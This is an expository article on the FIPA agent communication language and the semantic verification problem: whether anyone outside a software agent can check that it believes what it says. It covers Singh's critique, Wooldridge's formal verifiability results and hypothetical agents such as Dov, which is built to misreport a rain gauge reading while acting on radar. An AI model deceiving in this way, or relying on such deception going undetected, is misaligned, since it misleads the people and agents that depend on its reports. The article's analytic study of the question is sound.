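# Verifying the sincerity of artificial agents: the semantic verification problem in agent communication languages

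## What does the FIPA standard require of an agent that sends a message?

An agent communication language (ACL) is a standard set of message types, with defined meanings, for software agents from different makers. An agent is a program that acts and communicates on its own for a user or an organisation. For example, one agent might look for hotel rooms for a traveller while another sells rooms for a hotel. The best-known ACL comes from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began work in 1996 with companies and universities as its members. FIPA defined each message by what the sender believes and intends, so an agent must believe what it tells another agent. Critics replied that nobody outside a program can find out whether it believes anything, so nobody could enforce such a standard. This is the semantic verification problem, and how serious it is depends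 a good deal on the wording of the definitions, which grew out of some forty years of work in philosophy and artificial intelligence.

### Why agents need a common language

Programs on different machines could exchange data long before anyone spoke of agents. In a remote procedure call, for instance, one program runs a named procedure inside another, so its programmer has to know beforehand which procedures the other program offers. Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999), in *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, contrasted this with an ACL message, in which the sender describes the state of affairs it wants and leaves the receiver to work out how to achieve it. Neither side has to reveal its internals. Labrou and Finin, in *Semantics and Conversations for an Agent Communication Language*, listed the differences that such a language has to work across: hardware, operating systems,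 architectures, programming languages, and ways of representing and reasoning about knowledge. Two agents that share none of these can still communicate if they agree on what it means to inform or to request.

That prospect attracted telecommunications and electronics firms in particular. Labrou and colleagues name Alcatel, British Telecom, France Télécom, Hitachi, NEC and Siemens among FIPA's early and active members.

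A FIPA message has an outer and an inner part. The inner part is the content, such as a statement about the weather, written in any language the two agents choose, such as the programming language Prolog. The outer part names the sender, the receiver and the performative, the word that shows which act the message performs. FIPA calls such an act a "communicative act". The FIPA (2002) standard contains 22 of them, from accepting a proposal to subscribing to price updates, all built from four primitives: inform, request, confirm and disconfirm.

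### From speech acts to planned acts

The idea that a message is an act comes from the British philosopher J. L. Austin, who set it out in lectures at Harvard in 1955. Somebody who says "I resign" is resigning, not describing a resignation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)*, Austin came to think that every use of language, not just such special formulas, has a performative dimension. He also distinguished the act a speaker performs in saying something, such as a warning, from what he called its perlocutionary effect on the hearer, such as alarm.

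The American philosopher John Searle turned Austin's observations into a system in 1969. He gave each kind of speech act a set of conditions, including a sincerity condition. A speaker who asserts something should believe it, and a speaker who promises something should intend to do it. For both philosophers, an insincere promise is still a promise, although the speaker has abused the act. FIPA's definitions differ on this point.

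Computer scientists took up speech acts through work on planning. A planning program of the 1970s used operators, each with preconditions and effects. To push a box, for example, a robot must stand next to it, and afterwards the box is somewhere else. The program searched for a chain of operators that led from the present situation to its goal. In *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, Cohen and Perrault proposed treating utterances the same way, arguing that people plan what they say to change their listeners' beliefs and goals. They wrote operators for requesting and informing, and compared them with Searle's conditions. A single plan could now contain both physical acts and utterances, and the preconditions included the speaker's beliefs.

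Plans of this kind need an account of intention. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave one in a logic where an agent intends something when it has chosen it and sticks to that choice. David Sadek, a researcher at France Télécom, developed a similar logic in his 1991 doctoral thesis and derived communicative acts from it. In *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou and Finin trace FIPA's semantics to Cohen and Levesque, and its present form mainly to Sadek.

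The ideas in the thesis entered the standard through *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, in which Sadek, Bretier and Panaget submitted Arcol, the communication language of a France Télécom system called Artimis. Artimis held conversations with people in natural language, and its demonstration version answered questions about a directory of telephone services. It was built around an inference engine that reasoned directly with Sadek's logic. Because the program handled beliefs and intentions as formulas, Sadek and colleagues could guarantee that Artimis followed its specification "soundly and completely".

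Arcol's main rival was KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), which a largely academic consortium began developing with US government money in about 1990. KQML treats each agent as a knowledge base that other agents can query and update. In its first years it had only informal English definitions, which Sadek and colleagues criticized as vague and ambiguous.

FIPA adopted Arcol's definitions almost symbol for symbol. *FIPA 97 specification* (Chiariglione, 1998) announced that version 2.0 had been approved, with the communication language as its second part. The 2002 standard still contains whole paragraphs of the French submission, and in one of its examples an agent asks another whether Lannion is in Normandy.

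### The vocabulary of mental states

FIPA wrote its definitions in a logic called SL (Semantic Language), which has three basic mental operators.

The first is belief, written B_i p for an agent i and a proposition p. An agent believes a proposition when it is true in every situation the agent regards as possible. Logicians call this system KD45, after its four rules. Under K, an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. Under D, it never believes both p and not-p. Under 4, an agent that believes p also believes that it believes p, and under 5, an agent that does not believe p believes that it does not. No rule requires beliefs to be true, so an agent can be wrong about the world but not about what it believes. FIPA extends this self-knowledge to all the agent's attitudes, so an agent intends something exactly when it believes that it intends it. K is a strong idealisation, since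 no real program draws every consequence of its beliefs. FIPA cautiously reads B_i p as i "(implicitly)" believes p.

FIPA also has an operator for uncertainty, U_i p, which means that agent i is not sure of p but thinks it more likely to be true than false. An agent cannot both believe p and be uncertain about it. The third operator, C_i p, represents choice and means that i desires p to hold now.

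Intention is built from these. An agent has a persistent goal, PG_i p, when it has p as a goal and keeps that goal until it comes to believe that p has been achieved or cannot be. An intention, I_i p, is a persistent goal that also makes the agent act.

The last two pieces of notation are abbreviations. Bif_j φ means that agent j believes either φ or not-φ. Uif_j φ means that j believes neither but thinks one is more likely than the other.

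### Telling another agent that it is raining

Each definition has two entries. The feasibility precondition (FP) is what must hold of the sender's mental state for it to perform the act. The rational effect (RE) is the result for which an agent chooses the act; in his earlier papers Sadek had used Austin's word "perlocutionary" for it. The entry for inform, in which agent i informs agent j that φ, reads:

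```
<i, inform (j, φ)>
   FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ¬B_i (Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
   RE:  B_j φ
```

Let φ be the proposition that it is raining. The first half of the precondition, B_i φ, is the sincerity condition, which requires i to believe that it is raining, whether or not it is. If a faulty sensor makes i believe that it is raining on a dry day, i still conforms when it reports rain. But i breaks the standard if it reports rain while believing that the day is dry, even if it is raining.

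The second half concerns relevance, and forbids i to send the message if i believes that j already has a view on the matter, whether firm or tentative. The negation stands outside the belief operator, so i need not find out whether j has one, and an agent that knows nothing about j meets this condition. FIPA needed this clause to distinguish inform from confirm and disconfirm. An agent confirms a proposition when it believes that the receiver is uncertain of it, and disconfirms a proposition when it believes that the receiver wrongly accepts it or leans towards it. For an agent i that believes it is raining, the three definitions give the following result.

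| What i believes about j | What i may send |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | inform: it is raining |
| j is unsure but thinks rain likelier than not | confirm: it is raining |
| j believes, or leans towards believing, that it is dry | disconfirm: it is dry |
| j already believes that it is raining | none of the three |
| j has checked the weather and made up its mind, but i does not know which way | none of the three |

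Sadek and colleagues wanted at most one act to be available in any situation. The definitions achieve that, but they leave no act available in the last row. Agent i believes that j has a view, which rules out inform, but does not know what the view is, so it can neither confirm nor disconfirm. Agent i knows that it is raining and suspects that j may be about to leave without an umbrella, but has no primitive act for telling j about the rain.

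The rational effect, B_j φ, is that j comes to believe that it is raining. FIPA does not guarantee this effect but leaves it to the receiver, whose response depends on how far it trusts the sender's sincerity and reliability. Labrou and Finin conclude that an agent complies if the feasibility precondition holds when it sends the message, whether or not the rational effect follows. FIPA's requirements on an informing agent therefore concern only that agent's own state at the moment of sending.

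FIPA's prose description also requires an informing agent to intend that the receiver believe the proposition, a condition missing from the precondition. In the formal model, this condition follows from a general rule (property 3) that an agent which intends to perform a communicative act also intends its rational effect. An agent that sends true weather reports only to fill a log, without intending anyone to believe them, does not meet this condition.

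FIPA acknowledged in a footnote to the confirm act that an agent might not want to be sincere, for example to protect confidential information, but it placed such cases beyond the scope of the specification.

### The longer definition behind the short one

The formula above is what FIPA calls the "operationalised" version. In an annex on the formal basis of the language, FIPA also gives the complete theoretical version of the precondition:

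```
FP:  B_i φ  ∧  ⋀(n>1) ¬AB_{n,i,j} ¬B_i φ
            ∧  ¬B_i B_j φ  ∧  ⋀(n>2) ¬AB_{n,i,j} B_j φ
```

Here AB_{n,i,j} stands for a chain of n belief operators that alternate between the two agents (B_i B_j B_i ...), and the large ⋀ joins one condition for every value of n. The first family of conditions begins at n = 2, where agent i must not believe that j believes that i does not believe it is raining. At n = 4, i must not believe that j believes that i believes that j believes that i does not believe it is raining. The second family follows the same pattern for whether j already knows if it is raining. Every second condition repeats the one before it, because each agent knows what it believes, but infinitely many distinct conditions remain.

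No program could check such a list item by item. But each of these further conditions is the absence of a belief, so an agent that forms no beliefs about what others believe satisfies them all at once. The problem arises for more sophisticated agents that do form such beliefs.

The short and long versions differ in substance. Suppose i believes that it is raining but believes that j thinks i does not believe this, perhaps because j regards i as a habitual liar. The short version permits i to inform j that it is raining, while the long version forbids it. FIPA included the long formula "for completeness only", so an implementer has reason to follow the short one. But the definition and the theory that motivated it then give different results in a case that bears directly on trust.

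### Two definitions of a request

An agent that wants another agent to do something sends a request. In the main text of the 2002 standard the definition is:

```
<i, request (j, a)>
   FP:  FP(a)[i\j]  ∧  B_i Agent(j, a)  ∧  ¬B_i I_j Done(a)
   RE:  Done(a)
```

Done(a) means that action a has just taken place, and Agent(j, a) means that j performs it. If i asks j to open a file, i must believe that j would be the one to open it, and must not believe that j already intends to. The first term, FP(a)[i\j], covers the preconditions of the action that concern i's own mental state. The rational effect is that the file is open, and again nothing guarantees it. FIPA gives the example of Harry, who wants a barbecue and asks Sally whether it is raining. Harry can reasonably hope for an answer, but Sally is independent and may be busy.

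In the annex, the last part of the precondition is instead B_i ¬PG_j Done(a), which means that i must believe that j does not have the action as a persistent goal. The English sentence "i does not think that j will do it" can express either version, but the two are not logically equivalent. An agent with no beliefs about j's plans meets the condition in the main text, which requires only the absence of a certain belief, but not the one in the annex, which requires a definite belief about another agent's internal state. It is hard to see how an agent in an open network would acquire such a belief.

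The annex is stricter, since any agent that satisfies it also satisfies the main text, but the reverse does not hold. Every intention is a persistent goal, so if i believes that j has no such goal, then i also believes, by rule K, that j has no such intention. By rule D, i then cannot believe that j has that intention.

The annex took its stricter condition for request from an older text, while the main text of 2002 has a weaker one. Arcol's request already had the stricter condition. The change history of a draft by FIPA (2000) records that in July of that year the editors appended the formal semantics from document OC00003, which FIPA lists as the 1997 specification of the communication language. The status of the two parts does not settle which condition applies. The annex is titled "informative", but FIPA states in its opening lines that agents which claim to conform must behave in accordance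 with it. FIPA also states there that the annex introduces nothing new, although for request its condition is stricter than the main text's.

The conditions on requests also apply to questions, because an agent that asks whether it is raining is requesting that the other agent inform it one way or the other. FIPA requires that the asker neither believe an answer nor lean towards one. An agent therefore violates the standard if it uses FIPA's query to test another agent's honesty in the obvious way, by asking something to which it already knows the answer.

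### What the receiver may assume

The definitions so far bind the sender. Two general rules in the annex let the receiver use them too. Arcol had both rules, and they explain why FIPA's members might want mental definitions, since a message that reveals the sender's state of mind is more useful to a planning agent than data alone.

Property 4 concerns intention. An agent that observes a communicative act should believe that whoever performed it intends the rational effect. In symbols, for an observer i and a sender j:

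```
B_i ( Done(a) ∧ Agent(j, a)  →  I_j RE(a) )
```

When the message about rain arrives, the receiver may conclude that the sender wants it to believe that it is raining. FIPA also gives a stricter version, in which the sender intends the receiver to recognise this intention.

Property 5 concerns preconditions. An agent that observes an act may believe that those preconditions which persist after the act hold:

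```
B_i ( Done(a)  →  FP(a) )
```

From the message about rain, the receiver may thus conclude that the sender believes it is raining, but not that it is raining. To conclude that, the receiver would also have to judge whether the sender is reliable, which FIPA leaves open. Property 5 fits the relevance condition less well. FIPA applies the property to every precondition that does not refer to time, which includes the relevance condition. But just after sending the message, the sender may well believe that the receiver now has a view, so the condition may no longer hold.

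Property 5 is also stronger than FIPA's prose suggests. In the prose, a receiver is entitled to believe that the sender is sincere, and may trust it more or less. In the logic, property 5 is valid, which means that it holds for every agent in every situation. By rule K, a receiver that believes an inform has taken place must then believe that the sender believes the content, so it cannot suspect a lie. To save the formula, one has to say that a liar has not performed an inform at all. FIPA takes this position in the annex, which states that an agent is able to inform another that p "only if" it believes p. Austin and Searle, by contrast, hold that an insincere speaker does perform the act. Under FIPA's definition, a receiver that gets a message labelled "inform" must still work out whether the sender really performed an inform, which depends on the same hidden belief as before.

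### Any program may be an agent

Artimis held its beliefs as formulas, so a France Télécom engineer who wanted to know whether it believed something had somewhere to look. FIPA kept the definitions and dropped the architecture. The formal model, it wrote, is neither a proposed architecture nor a structural model of agent design. An agent's goals and intentions may be explicit terms in the data structures of a BDI agent, a type of program that stores beliefs, desires and intentions as such. They may equally be implicit in "the call stack and programming assumptions" of a simple Java or database agent. (The call stack is the computer's running record of which procedures a program is in the middle of executing.)

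A ten-line Java program with no list of beliefs could read a rain gauge once a minute and send an inform message whenever the gauge is wet. Its belief that it is raining might be the number in a variable, or the fact that execution has reached the line after the test. Its intention to inform the other agent might be only the fact that this line runs next. FIPA accepts the program as an agent and holds it to the same precondition as Artimis. The program must believe that it is raining, and it must not believe that the receiver already has a view on whether it is raining.

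We can easily accept that the program meets the second condition, since nothing in it concerns the receiver's views. We can also accept that it meets the first if someone who knows the program counts a wet reading on the gauge as a belief. But FIPA gives no rule for deciding this, and it acknowledges in the same annex that it has not solved the problem of testing conformance. Labrou and colleagues expected that when the code contains nothing that corresponds to belief or intention, programmers would most likely follow their intuitive understanding of what the message types mean.

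## Why can an outside observer not check that an agent complies?

FIPA accepts almost any program as an agent, so observers have no agreed part of an agent to inspect when they want to know whether it believes its own messages. Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, based a general argument against mentalistic semantics on this difficulty. Mentalistic semantics defines messages by the beliefs, intentions and other mental states of sender and receiver. Singh presented an early version of the argument to FIPA in April 1997, when the first specification was a draft, and published the full argument in December 1998.

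Singh agreed with FIPA that agents from different vendors could not yet communicate with one another, that KQML had split into dialects, and that fixing this would require a formal semantics. But he thought FIPA had chosen the wrong thing to formalise.

### From a common language to a compliance test

Singh's argument runs as follows:

1. Agents from different makers can understand each other only if they all use a word such as "inform" in the same way. A common language must therefore bind the people who build agents. In the vocabulary of standards, it must be normative.
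2. A binding standard needs a test of compliance. When an interaction breaks down, somebody has to be able to find out which program broke the rules.
3. The test needs public evidence, which people other than the sender's own designers can examine.
4. Beliefs and intentions are private. If a standard consists of conditions on them, nobody can test compliance with it, so it cannot bind anyone.

Suppose a hotel's agent informs a traveller's agent that a room is free, and the traveller arrives to find the room taken. The hotel's agent may have lied, or it may have relied on an old database entry. Under FIPA's definition of inform, only a lie would break the standard. An arbitrator would therefore have to establish what the hotel's agent believed when it sent the message, but the hotel may well refuse to hand over source code that contains trade secrets.

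The first and third premises are hard to dispute for open networks, where strangers contribute the agents. The second is more doubtful. A rule that catches some offenders may still be worth having, although Singh held that a standard is useless if nobody can determine compliance with it. The argument does show that a sincerity condition without a test cannot settle a dispute between two vendors.

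Singh thought the same definitions were reasonable for Artimis because that program dealt only with its human user. In electronic commerce, agents negotiate for owners with opposing interests, some of whom would gain from a lie.

### Avi tells Bob that it is raining

In Singh's example, an agent called Avi tells another agent, Bob, that it is raining. Avi complies only if it believes this, and an outside observer cannot check whether it does.

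An explicit record in an agent's program does not settle what the agent believes. Suppose Avi believes that it is raining exactly when its program contains a data structure called "beliefs" with the entry "raining" in it. This test is clear, but most practical programs, including the small Java programs that FIPA expressly admits, have no such structure. They would therefore have no beliefs and could never comply when they inform anyone of anything. The test is also doubtful for programs that do keep such a record, because two agents can hold identical lists and use them differently. If one closes the windows because of the entry "raining" and the other never reads the entry, it would be odd to insist that both believe it is raining.

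The alternative is to drop the requirement for an explicit record, as FIPA does. Singh objected that anybody could then claim anything about what Avi believes. Philosophers say we take the intentional stance when we describe a system in terms of beliefs and intentions, whatever it is made of. Singh accepted that this stance helps people design agents. But it does not single out one set of beliefs for an arbitrary program.

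Compliance then depends on documentation. If the designer writes in Avi's manual that the variable "wet" represents a belief about rain, Avi complies. If the designer deletes that sentence, the code and behaviour stay the same, but there are no longer grounds for saying that Avi complies. Singh pointed out the absurd consequence that a programmer could prove a program correct by adding a comment that it is correct.

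This criticism of FIPA is fair, because FIPA gives no rule for identifying beliefs in a program. The criticism would be weaker against a standard that specified in advance which states count as beliefs, since designers could no longer choose an interpretation that suited them. Singh allowed for such a standard, and wrote that any protocol that requires sincerity must also supply criteria for evaluating an agent's beliefs.

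Messages about future actions raise the same difficulty. In one of FIPA's examples, an agent agrees to deliver a box. FIPA defines this agreement as informing the other agent that it intends to make the delivery. An observer can see whether the box arrives, but this does not show whether the agent had that intention when it agreed, as FIPA requires. An agent that had the intention may have met an obstacle, and an agent that lacked it may have formed it later and delivered the box.

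### Seeing the code and finding a belief in it

Avi's case contains two difficulties that need different remedies. The first is access to the agent's code and internal state. The second is attribution, which requires a rule for deciding which internal states or behaviour count as a given belief. Singh (1999) described both in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*. He wrote that nobody can verify mental concepts without access to an agent's internal construction, and that under the theories of the time nobody could uniquely determine an agent's beliefs even with full knowledge of that construction.

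Only outsiders lack access to the code, and they can sometimes get it, for example if a court orders the hotel to produce it or a vendor publishes it. The lack of an attribution rule affects everyone, including Avi's own programmer, who can print the value of every variable and still have no way to decide which of them is the belief that it is raining. In *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, Wooldridge (1999) treated conformance as a problem of program verification and met the same obstacle. He called it trivial to test a message's syntax, but wrote that nobody yet understood how to attribute FIPA-like mental states to programs.

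France Télécom's engineers had neither difficulty with Artimis, but someone who receives a message from a stranger's program has both.

### Two agents that send the same messages

Even with a perfect rule for attributing beliefs to agents, an observer who sees only messages cannot always tell a sincere agent from an insincere one. Suppose that one agent, Avi, gets its information from a rain gauge on the roof and reports what the gauge shows. A second agent, Dov, has an identical gauge and also receives weather radar images. Dov relies on the radar for all its own actions, such as rolling in an awning when rain comes, but its owner has programmed it to report the gauge reading to customers. Suppose also that everyone accepts, for now, that Avi believes the gauge and Dov believes the radar. On Tuesday a garden sprinkler wets both gauges.

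| | Gauges | Radar | Avi's message | Dov's message | Does Avi believe its message? | Does Dov believe its message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | wet | rain | it is raining | it is raining | yes | yes |
| Tuesday | wet | clear | it is raining | it is raining | yes | no |
| Wednesday | dry | clear | it is not raining | it is not raining | yes | yes |

Avi meets the sincerity condition on all three days, although it is mistaken on Tuesday. Dov violates the condition on Tuesday, yet the two agents' messages are identical.

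Any test that judges compliance from the record of messages alone receives the same record for both agents, so it must return the same verdict for both and be wrong about one of them. A cleverer test, a longer record or further questions would not help, as long as Dov computes each answer from the gauge just as Avi does. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one account of what the agent believes. An observer who looked out of the window on Tuesday would learn that both messages were false, but not that one was an honest mistake and the other a lie.

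The example proves that no test of messages alone can be right about every possible agent, but such tests may still be useful for the agents that people actually build. Dov takes more work to write than Avi, and a vendor with nothing to gain from deception has no reason to do that work. However, a standard for communication between strangers is most needed where some vendors can gain from deception.

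An inspector who gains access to Dov's program must again decide which of its states count as beliefs. The inspector finds one variable for the gauge, set to "wet", and another for the radar, set to "clear". Dov's owner can argue that the gauge variable is the belief about rain, since it governs what Dov tells people, and that the radar variable is merely a setting for the awning, so Dov was sincere all along. This looks like special pleading, since Dov acts on the radar whenever it controls its own awning, but FIPA's definitions don't exclude it.

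### What an umbrella reveals

Dov's awning suggests that observers should watch what agents do as well as the messages they send. If someone tells us it is dry outside and then leaves with an umbrella, we suspect a lie, but only because we assume they want to stay dry.

Let p be the probability that an agent gives to rain, c the cost to it of carrying an umbrella, and L the cost of getting wet. Assume that the umbrella keeps it completely dry. Going without one then costs pL on average, and an agent that wants to keep its expected costs low takes the umbrella when

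```
pL > c,   that is, when   p > c/L
```

For an agent that hates getting wet, with c = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5 per cent, so it will carry an umbrella even when it thinks the probability of rain is only 10 per cent. In FIPA's terms, this agent does not believe that it is raining, or even lean towards believing it, so it could sincerely deny any such belief. If L is only 1.1, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent, and an agent that carries an umbrella is close to convinced that it is raining. A waterproof robot, for which L is zero, leaves the umbrella at home even when it is certain of rain.

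An observer who sees the umbrella therefore learns that p is above some threshold, but cannot tell what the threshold is without knowing the agent's preferences. The observer could try to set those preferences by paying the agent for accurate forecasts. This works only if the agent's owner values the payment more than the gains from deception, which is another assumption about what the owner wants.

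Singh reached the same conclusion in general terms. Observers might infer an agent's beliefs from its further messages or other actions, but not reliably without significant assumptions about its design and behaviour. Within one company those assumptions may be safe, because the same people wrote all the agents and chose their goals. We make similar assumptions about one another every day, such as that other people dislike getting wet, and they mostly hold. Observers have much less basis for such assumptions about a program from an unknown vendor.

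### What FIPA required and what it could test

FIPA's specification imposes requirements on agents without providing a way to prove that they comply. It makes the definition of every communicative act normative, so an agent that implements an act must implement it as defined. The only compulsory act is "not-understood", which an agent uses to report that it could not make sense of what another agent did. Like the rest of the library, this act is defined using primitives that refer to belief, so even an agent that implements no other act must meet a requirement about its own mental state.

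In the annex on the formal model, FIPA admits that conformance testing "is not a problem which has been solved" and leaves it to further work. Such testing would have to show unambiguously that a given implementation is correct with respect to the formal model. FIPA had already recognised the importance of conformance testing in its 1997 specification, as Wooldridge noted, but the December 2002 standard still included no test.

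A duty that nobody can check is logically consistent, but one may wonder what sort of document contains it. Standards bodies separate normative text, which binds, from informative text, which explains, and FIPA applied both words to the annex. Pitt and Mamdani (1999) used the same distinction in *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*. They saw fundamental limitations in any attempt to define an ACL by mental attitudes, and instead defined it by protocols, which are rules about which messages may follow which. They kept mental attitudes only to link what an agent "thinks" about a message's content to what it "does" in response, and formalised that link through normative and informative specifications. If we divide FIPA's standard in the same way, the order of messages can be normative, because anyone on the network can observe it, but the sincerity condition can be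 at most informative.

Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin, who worked on the semantics of KQML, saw the difficulty early. In *Towards a standard for an Agent Communication Language*, they remarked that the formal definitions could always serve as a reference that designers adhere to "simply by declaring compliance", although nobody could test the code.

In comments on FIPA's first draft, early in 1997, Labrou and Finin had also asked about agents that do not fit the theory behind the definitions. An agent with little memory might keep its goals in a list of fixed length and drop the recent ones when the list is full, and they asked whether such an agent has persistent goals in FIPA's sense. A very pessimistic agent might decide at once that each of its goals is unachievable and abandon them all, and the definition of a persistent goal would permit this. A programmer would have to settle such questions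 before asking whether the agent complies. Labrou and Finin recommended a standard that put fewer constraints on agents.

Labrou and Finin's own semantics for KQML only partly solves the problem. Under it, an agent believes a statement when the statement is true for that agent or the agent can prove it. For a program with a knowledge base, this amounts to a rule for attributing beliefs. But they left each system to define "provable", gave no formal definition of wanting or intending, and did not address how an outside observer would get access to an agent's internal state.

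### Do people need such checks?

People inform, promise and request even though they cannot inspect one another's beliefs. If English can have a sincerity condition that no one verifies, why shouldn't an artificial language have one?

Singh's answer is that convention determines what an act communicates in human languages. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, whether or not they meant to, and someone who presses "submit" on a shopping site has authorised a charge to their card. Singh took both cases as evidence that the public act counts regardless of the private intention. Pitt (2003), in *Constitutive Rules for Agent Communication Languages*, developed a similar idea from Searle, who held that speaking a language means following conventional rules. Pitt argued that such rules can also define the messages of artificial agents, and that this has significant computational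 advantages over defining them by mental states.

Mental states also matter less in an artificial language. A person who sees a raised arm has to consider the other person's intention to tell whether it is a signal or just exercise. In an ACL, as Singh pointed out, the type of act is written in the message itself.

Convention explains bids and purchases better than it explains assertions, because a convention can make a raised hand count as a bid but cannot make a weather report true. When someone reports the weather, or the state of a used car, the listener cares whether the speaker believes the report, and judges this from the speaker's motives and past record. Courts also convict people of perjury, which requires a judgment that the witness knew the statement was false. Many liars escape conviction, but few people would call the law useless because of that. So Singh went too far in calling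 a standard useless unless its users can determine compliance. Courts can, however, draw on much shared knowledge about human memory and motives. An arbitrator between two unfamiliar programs has little such knowledge about them, and would find it harder to judge what either of them believed.

### Definitions as advice to designers

A defender of FIPA could give up enforcement and keep the definitions as advice. An honest programmer would use them to decide when to use inform and when to use confirm.

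In 1998 Singh suggested that developers might use beliefs and intentions to design their own agents, without expecting to know the details of other developers' agents. He denied only that a purely mentalistic semantics could be a normative requirement on agents or their designers. Much of the dispute would have disappeared if FIPA had labelled its definitions as advice.

But if FIPA had used that label, the definition would be merely advice. A sender might not follow it, so a receiver could no longer rely on property 5 to conclude from an inform that the sender believes the content.

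The advice is not always good either. In another of Singh's examples, Avi and Bob have finished haggling, and Avi wants to close the deal by stating that the price is $5. Avi believes that Bob already accepts this price, so the relevance condition forbids Avi from informing Bob of it. A sensible designer would have Avi send the message anyway, because both sides need a formal end to the negotiation.

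In the late 1990s, there was little sign that programmers were following the definitions anyway. In the spring of 1998, Labrou and colleagues knew of no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA's language. They thought the semantics mattered much less in practice than the debate suggested, as long as nobody could tell whether an agent conformed to them. They saw more promise in conversation protocols, in which agents exchange messages following an agreed script, because these focus on behaviour that others can observe. They were careful not to call this a conformance test.

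### Catching an agent in a contradiction

Messages alone can sometimes reveal insincerity. If Avi informs Bob that it is raining and at the same moment informs a third agent that it is not, at least one of the messages must be insincere, because FIPA's logic rules out contradictory beliefs. Singh accepted that contradictory statements made at about the same time can help a listener infer what a speaker believes, but he held that agents in open environments cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere.

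Two contradictory messages may not show that Avi was insincere, partly because FIPA's condition applies at the moment each message is sent. If even a minute passes between them, the rain may have stopped and Avi may have changed its mind. To conclude that Avi broke the condition, the observer has to assume that its belief stayed the same, which is itself a claim about Avi's internal state. Even when the messages clearly contradict each other, the observer cannot tell which one was insincere.

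Whether a less direct contradiction shows insincerity depends on how well the agent reasons. Suppose Avi informs Bob that it is raining, that the match is off whenever it rains, and that the match is on. In FIPA's logic an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so no agent could believe all three statements at once. A real program might well hold all three in its database because it has never put the first two together. We would then have to either say that it has beliefs FIPA's logic does not allow, or call it insincere because it failed to make an inference.

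Labrou and Finin deliberately limited what a receiver may infer from an agent's messages. If Avi tells Bob that X holds and later that X implies Y, Bob may not infer that Avi believes Y. They explained that Avi might be a simple agent that draws no inferences, or it might not want other agents to hold it liable for its private reasoning. This limit is fairer to simple programs, but it also removes most of the contradictions that an observer could use to expose a liar.

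The method works best against careless agents. It would not detect Dov, which derives every message from the same gauge and so contradicts itself no more often than Avi does.

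## What do the formal accounts say can be verified, and by whom?

Singh made his case informally. In the same year Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist then at Queen Mary and Westfield College in London, formalized the problem mathematically. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Wooldridge (1998) called a semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. Making this definition exact requires deciding what the observer can use and how long the observer may take to reach an answer. Wooldridge extended the work in 2000.

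### When does a program respect the semantics?

Wooldridge's framework has these parts:

- an agent program, which is the code that the agent runs;
- the program's local states, each consisting of its current position in the code and the current values of its variables;
- a communication language, which contains messages such as "inform Bob that it is raining";
- a semantic language, in which the standard states its conditions on senders (for FIPA, this is the logic SL);
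- two functions that interpret these languages. One, here called C, takes a message and gives the condition on its sender. The other, S, takes a condition and gives the local states in which it is true.

A program respects the semantics when it sends message μ in local state l if l is one of the states in which the message's condition is true:

```
l ∈ S(C(μ))
```

The program as a whole conforms if this holds for every message it could ever send, in every state in which it could send it. Take a short program that reports rain:

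```
1  read the rain gauge into the variable wet
2  if wet is false, go to 1
3  inform Bob that it is raining
4  go to 1
```

If we set aside FIPA's relevance condition, C requires only that the sender believe it is raining. We also assume that, under S, the program has this belief in exactly those states where the variable "wet" is true. The program sends its message only at line 3, and it gets past line 2 only when "wet" is true, so it conforms. If the programmer deletes line 2, the program will report rain even when "wet" is false, so it will no longer conform. We can work out both results from the code without running the program or reading its messages.

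Checking whether an agent complies with the standard is ordinary program verification, with the standard's condition as the specification that the sending program has to meet. Agerri (2006), in a thesis on agent communication languages, warned that "semantics" can mean either what a "send" statement does when a program runs or what the standard demands of anyone who sends the message. An agent complies when its program's behaviour satisfies the standard's demands.

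FIPA supplied most of the framework's components. Its library lists the messages, SL is the semantic language, and the feasibility preconditions serve as C. But FIPA has no S, because it gives no rule for identifying a program's beliefs.

### Twenty true-or-false variables

Even a standard that includes S may be hard to check. Wooldridge examined verification in several example frameworks. The simplest kind uses propositional logic, whose formulas combine true-or-false statements with "and", "or" and "not", and we can work out directly how hard verification is there.

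A program might have 20 true-or-false variables, such as whether the gauge is wet or whether the battery is low. A formula G is true when the program sends its message, and a formula F is true when the standard permits the message. The program conforms if no combination of values makes G true and F false. A checker that tests the combinations one at a time must test all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 of them to confirm that the program conforms.

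One bad combination is enough to prove that the program does not conform, and anyone can confirm the proof by putting 20 values into two formulas. Nobody knows of a comparably short proof of conformance that is available in every case. Problems in which a "no" answer always has a quickly checkable proof belong to the class co-NP.

Checking conformance is also co-NP-complete, which means no problem in co-NP is harder. If a program sends its message in every state, G is always true, so the program conforms exactly when F is a tautology, that is, true under every combination of values. Testing whether a formula is a tautology is a standard co-NP-complete problem. A fast method for checking all such programs would therefore give a fast method for every problem in co-NP. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

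The time needed to test every combination of values grows quickly with the number of true-or-false variables. A checker that tests a million combinations a second needs about one second for 20 variables, nearly 13 days for 40, and more than 36,000 years for 60. A single 64-bit number takes up as much memory as 64 such variables. In practice, checking is often much faster, because the formulas engineers write usually have a structure that checking software can exploit, and such software often handles thousands of variables. If P does not equal NP, as most computer scientists believe, a co-NP-completeness result rules out a guarantee of speed, but many particular programs are still easy to check.

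A standard that requires the sender to know its message is true need not be harder to check than one that requires only that the message be true. Suppose there are 20 binary variables and every combination is possible. The agent can read 12 of them, and the other eight describe things outside it. On a common definition, the agent knows a statement if, given the 12 values it can read, the statement is true under every setting of the other eight. If an agent may inform others only of what it knows, a checker searches the 1,048,576 combinations for one in which the agent sends the message and the message is false. Checking for truth alone takes the same search, and under either standard one such combination proves a violation.

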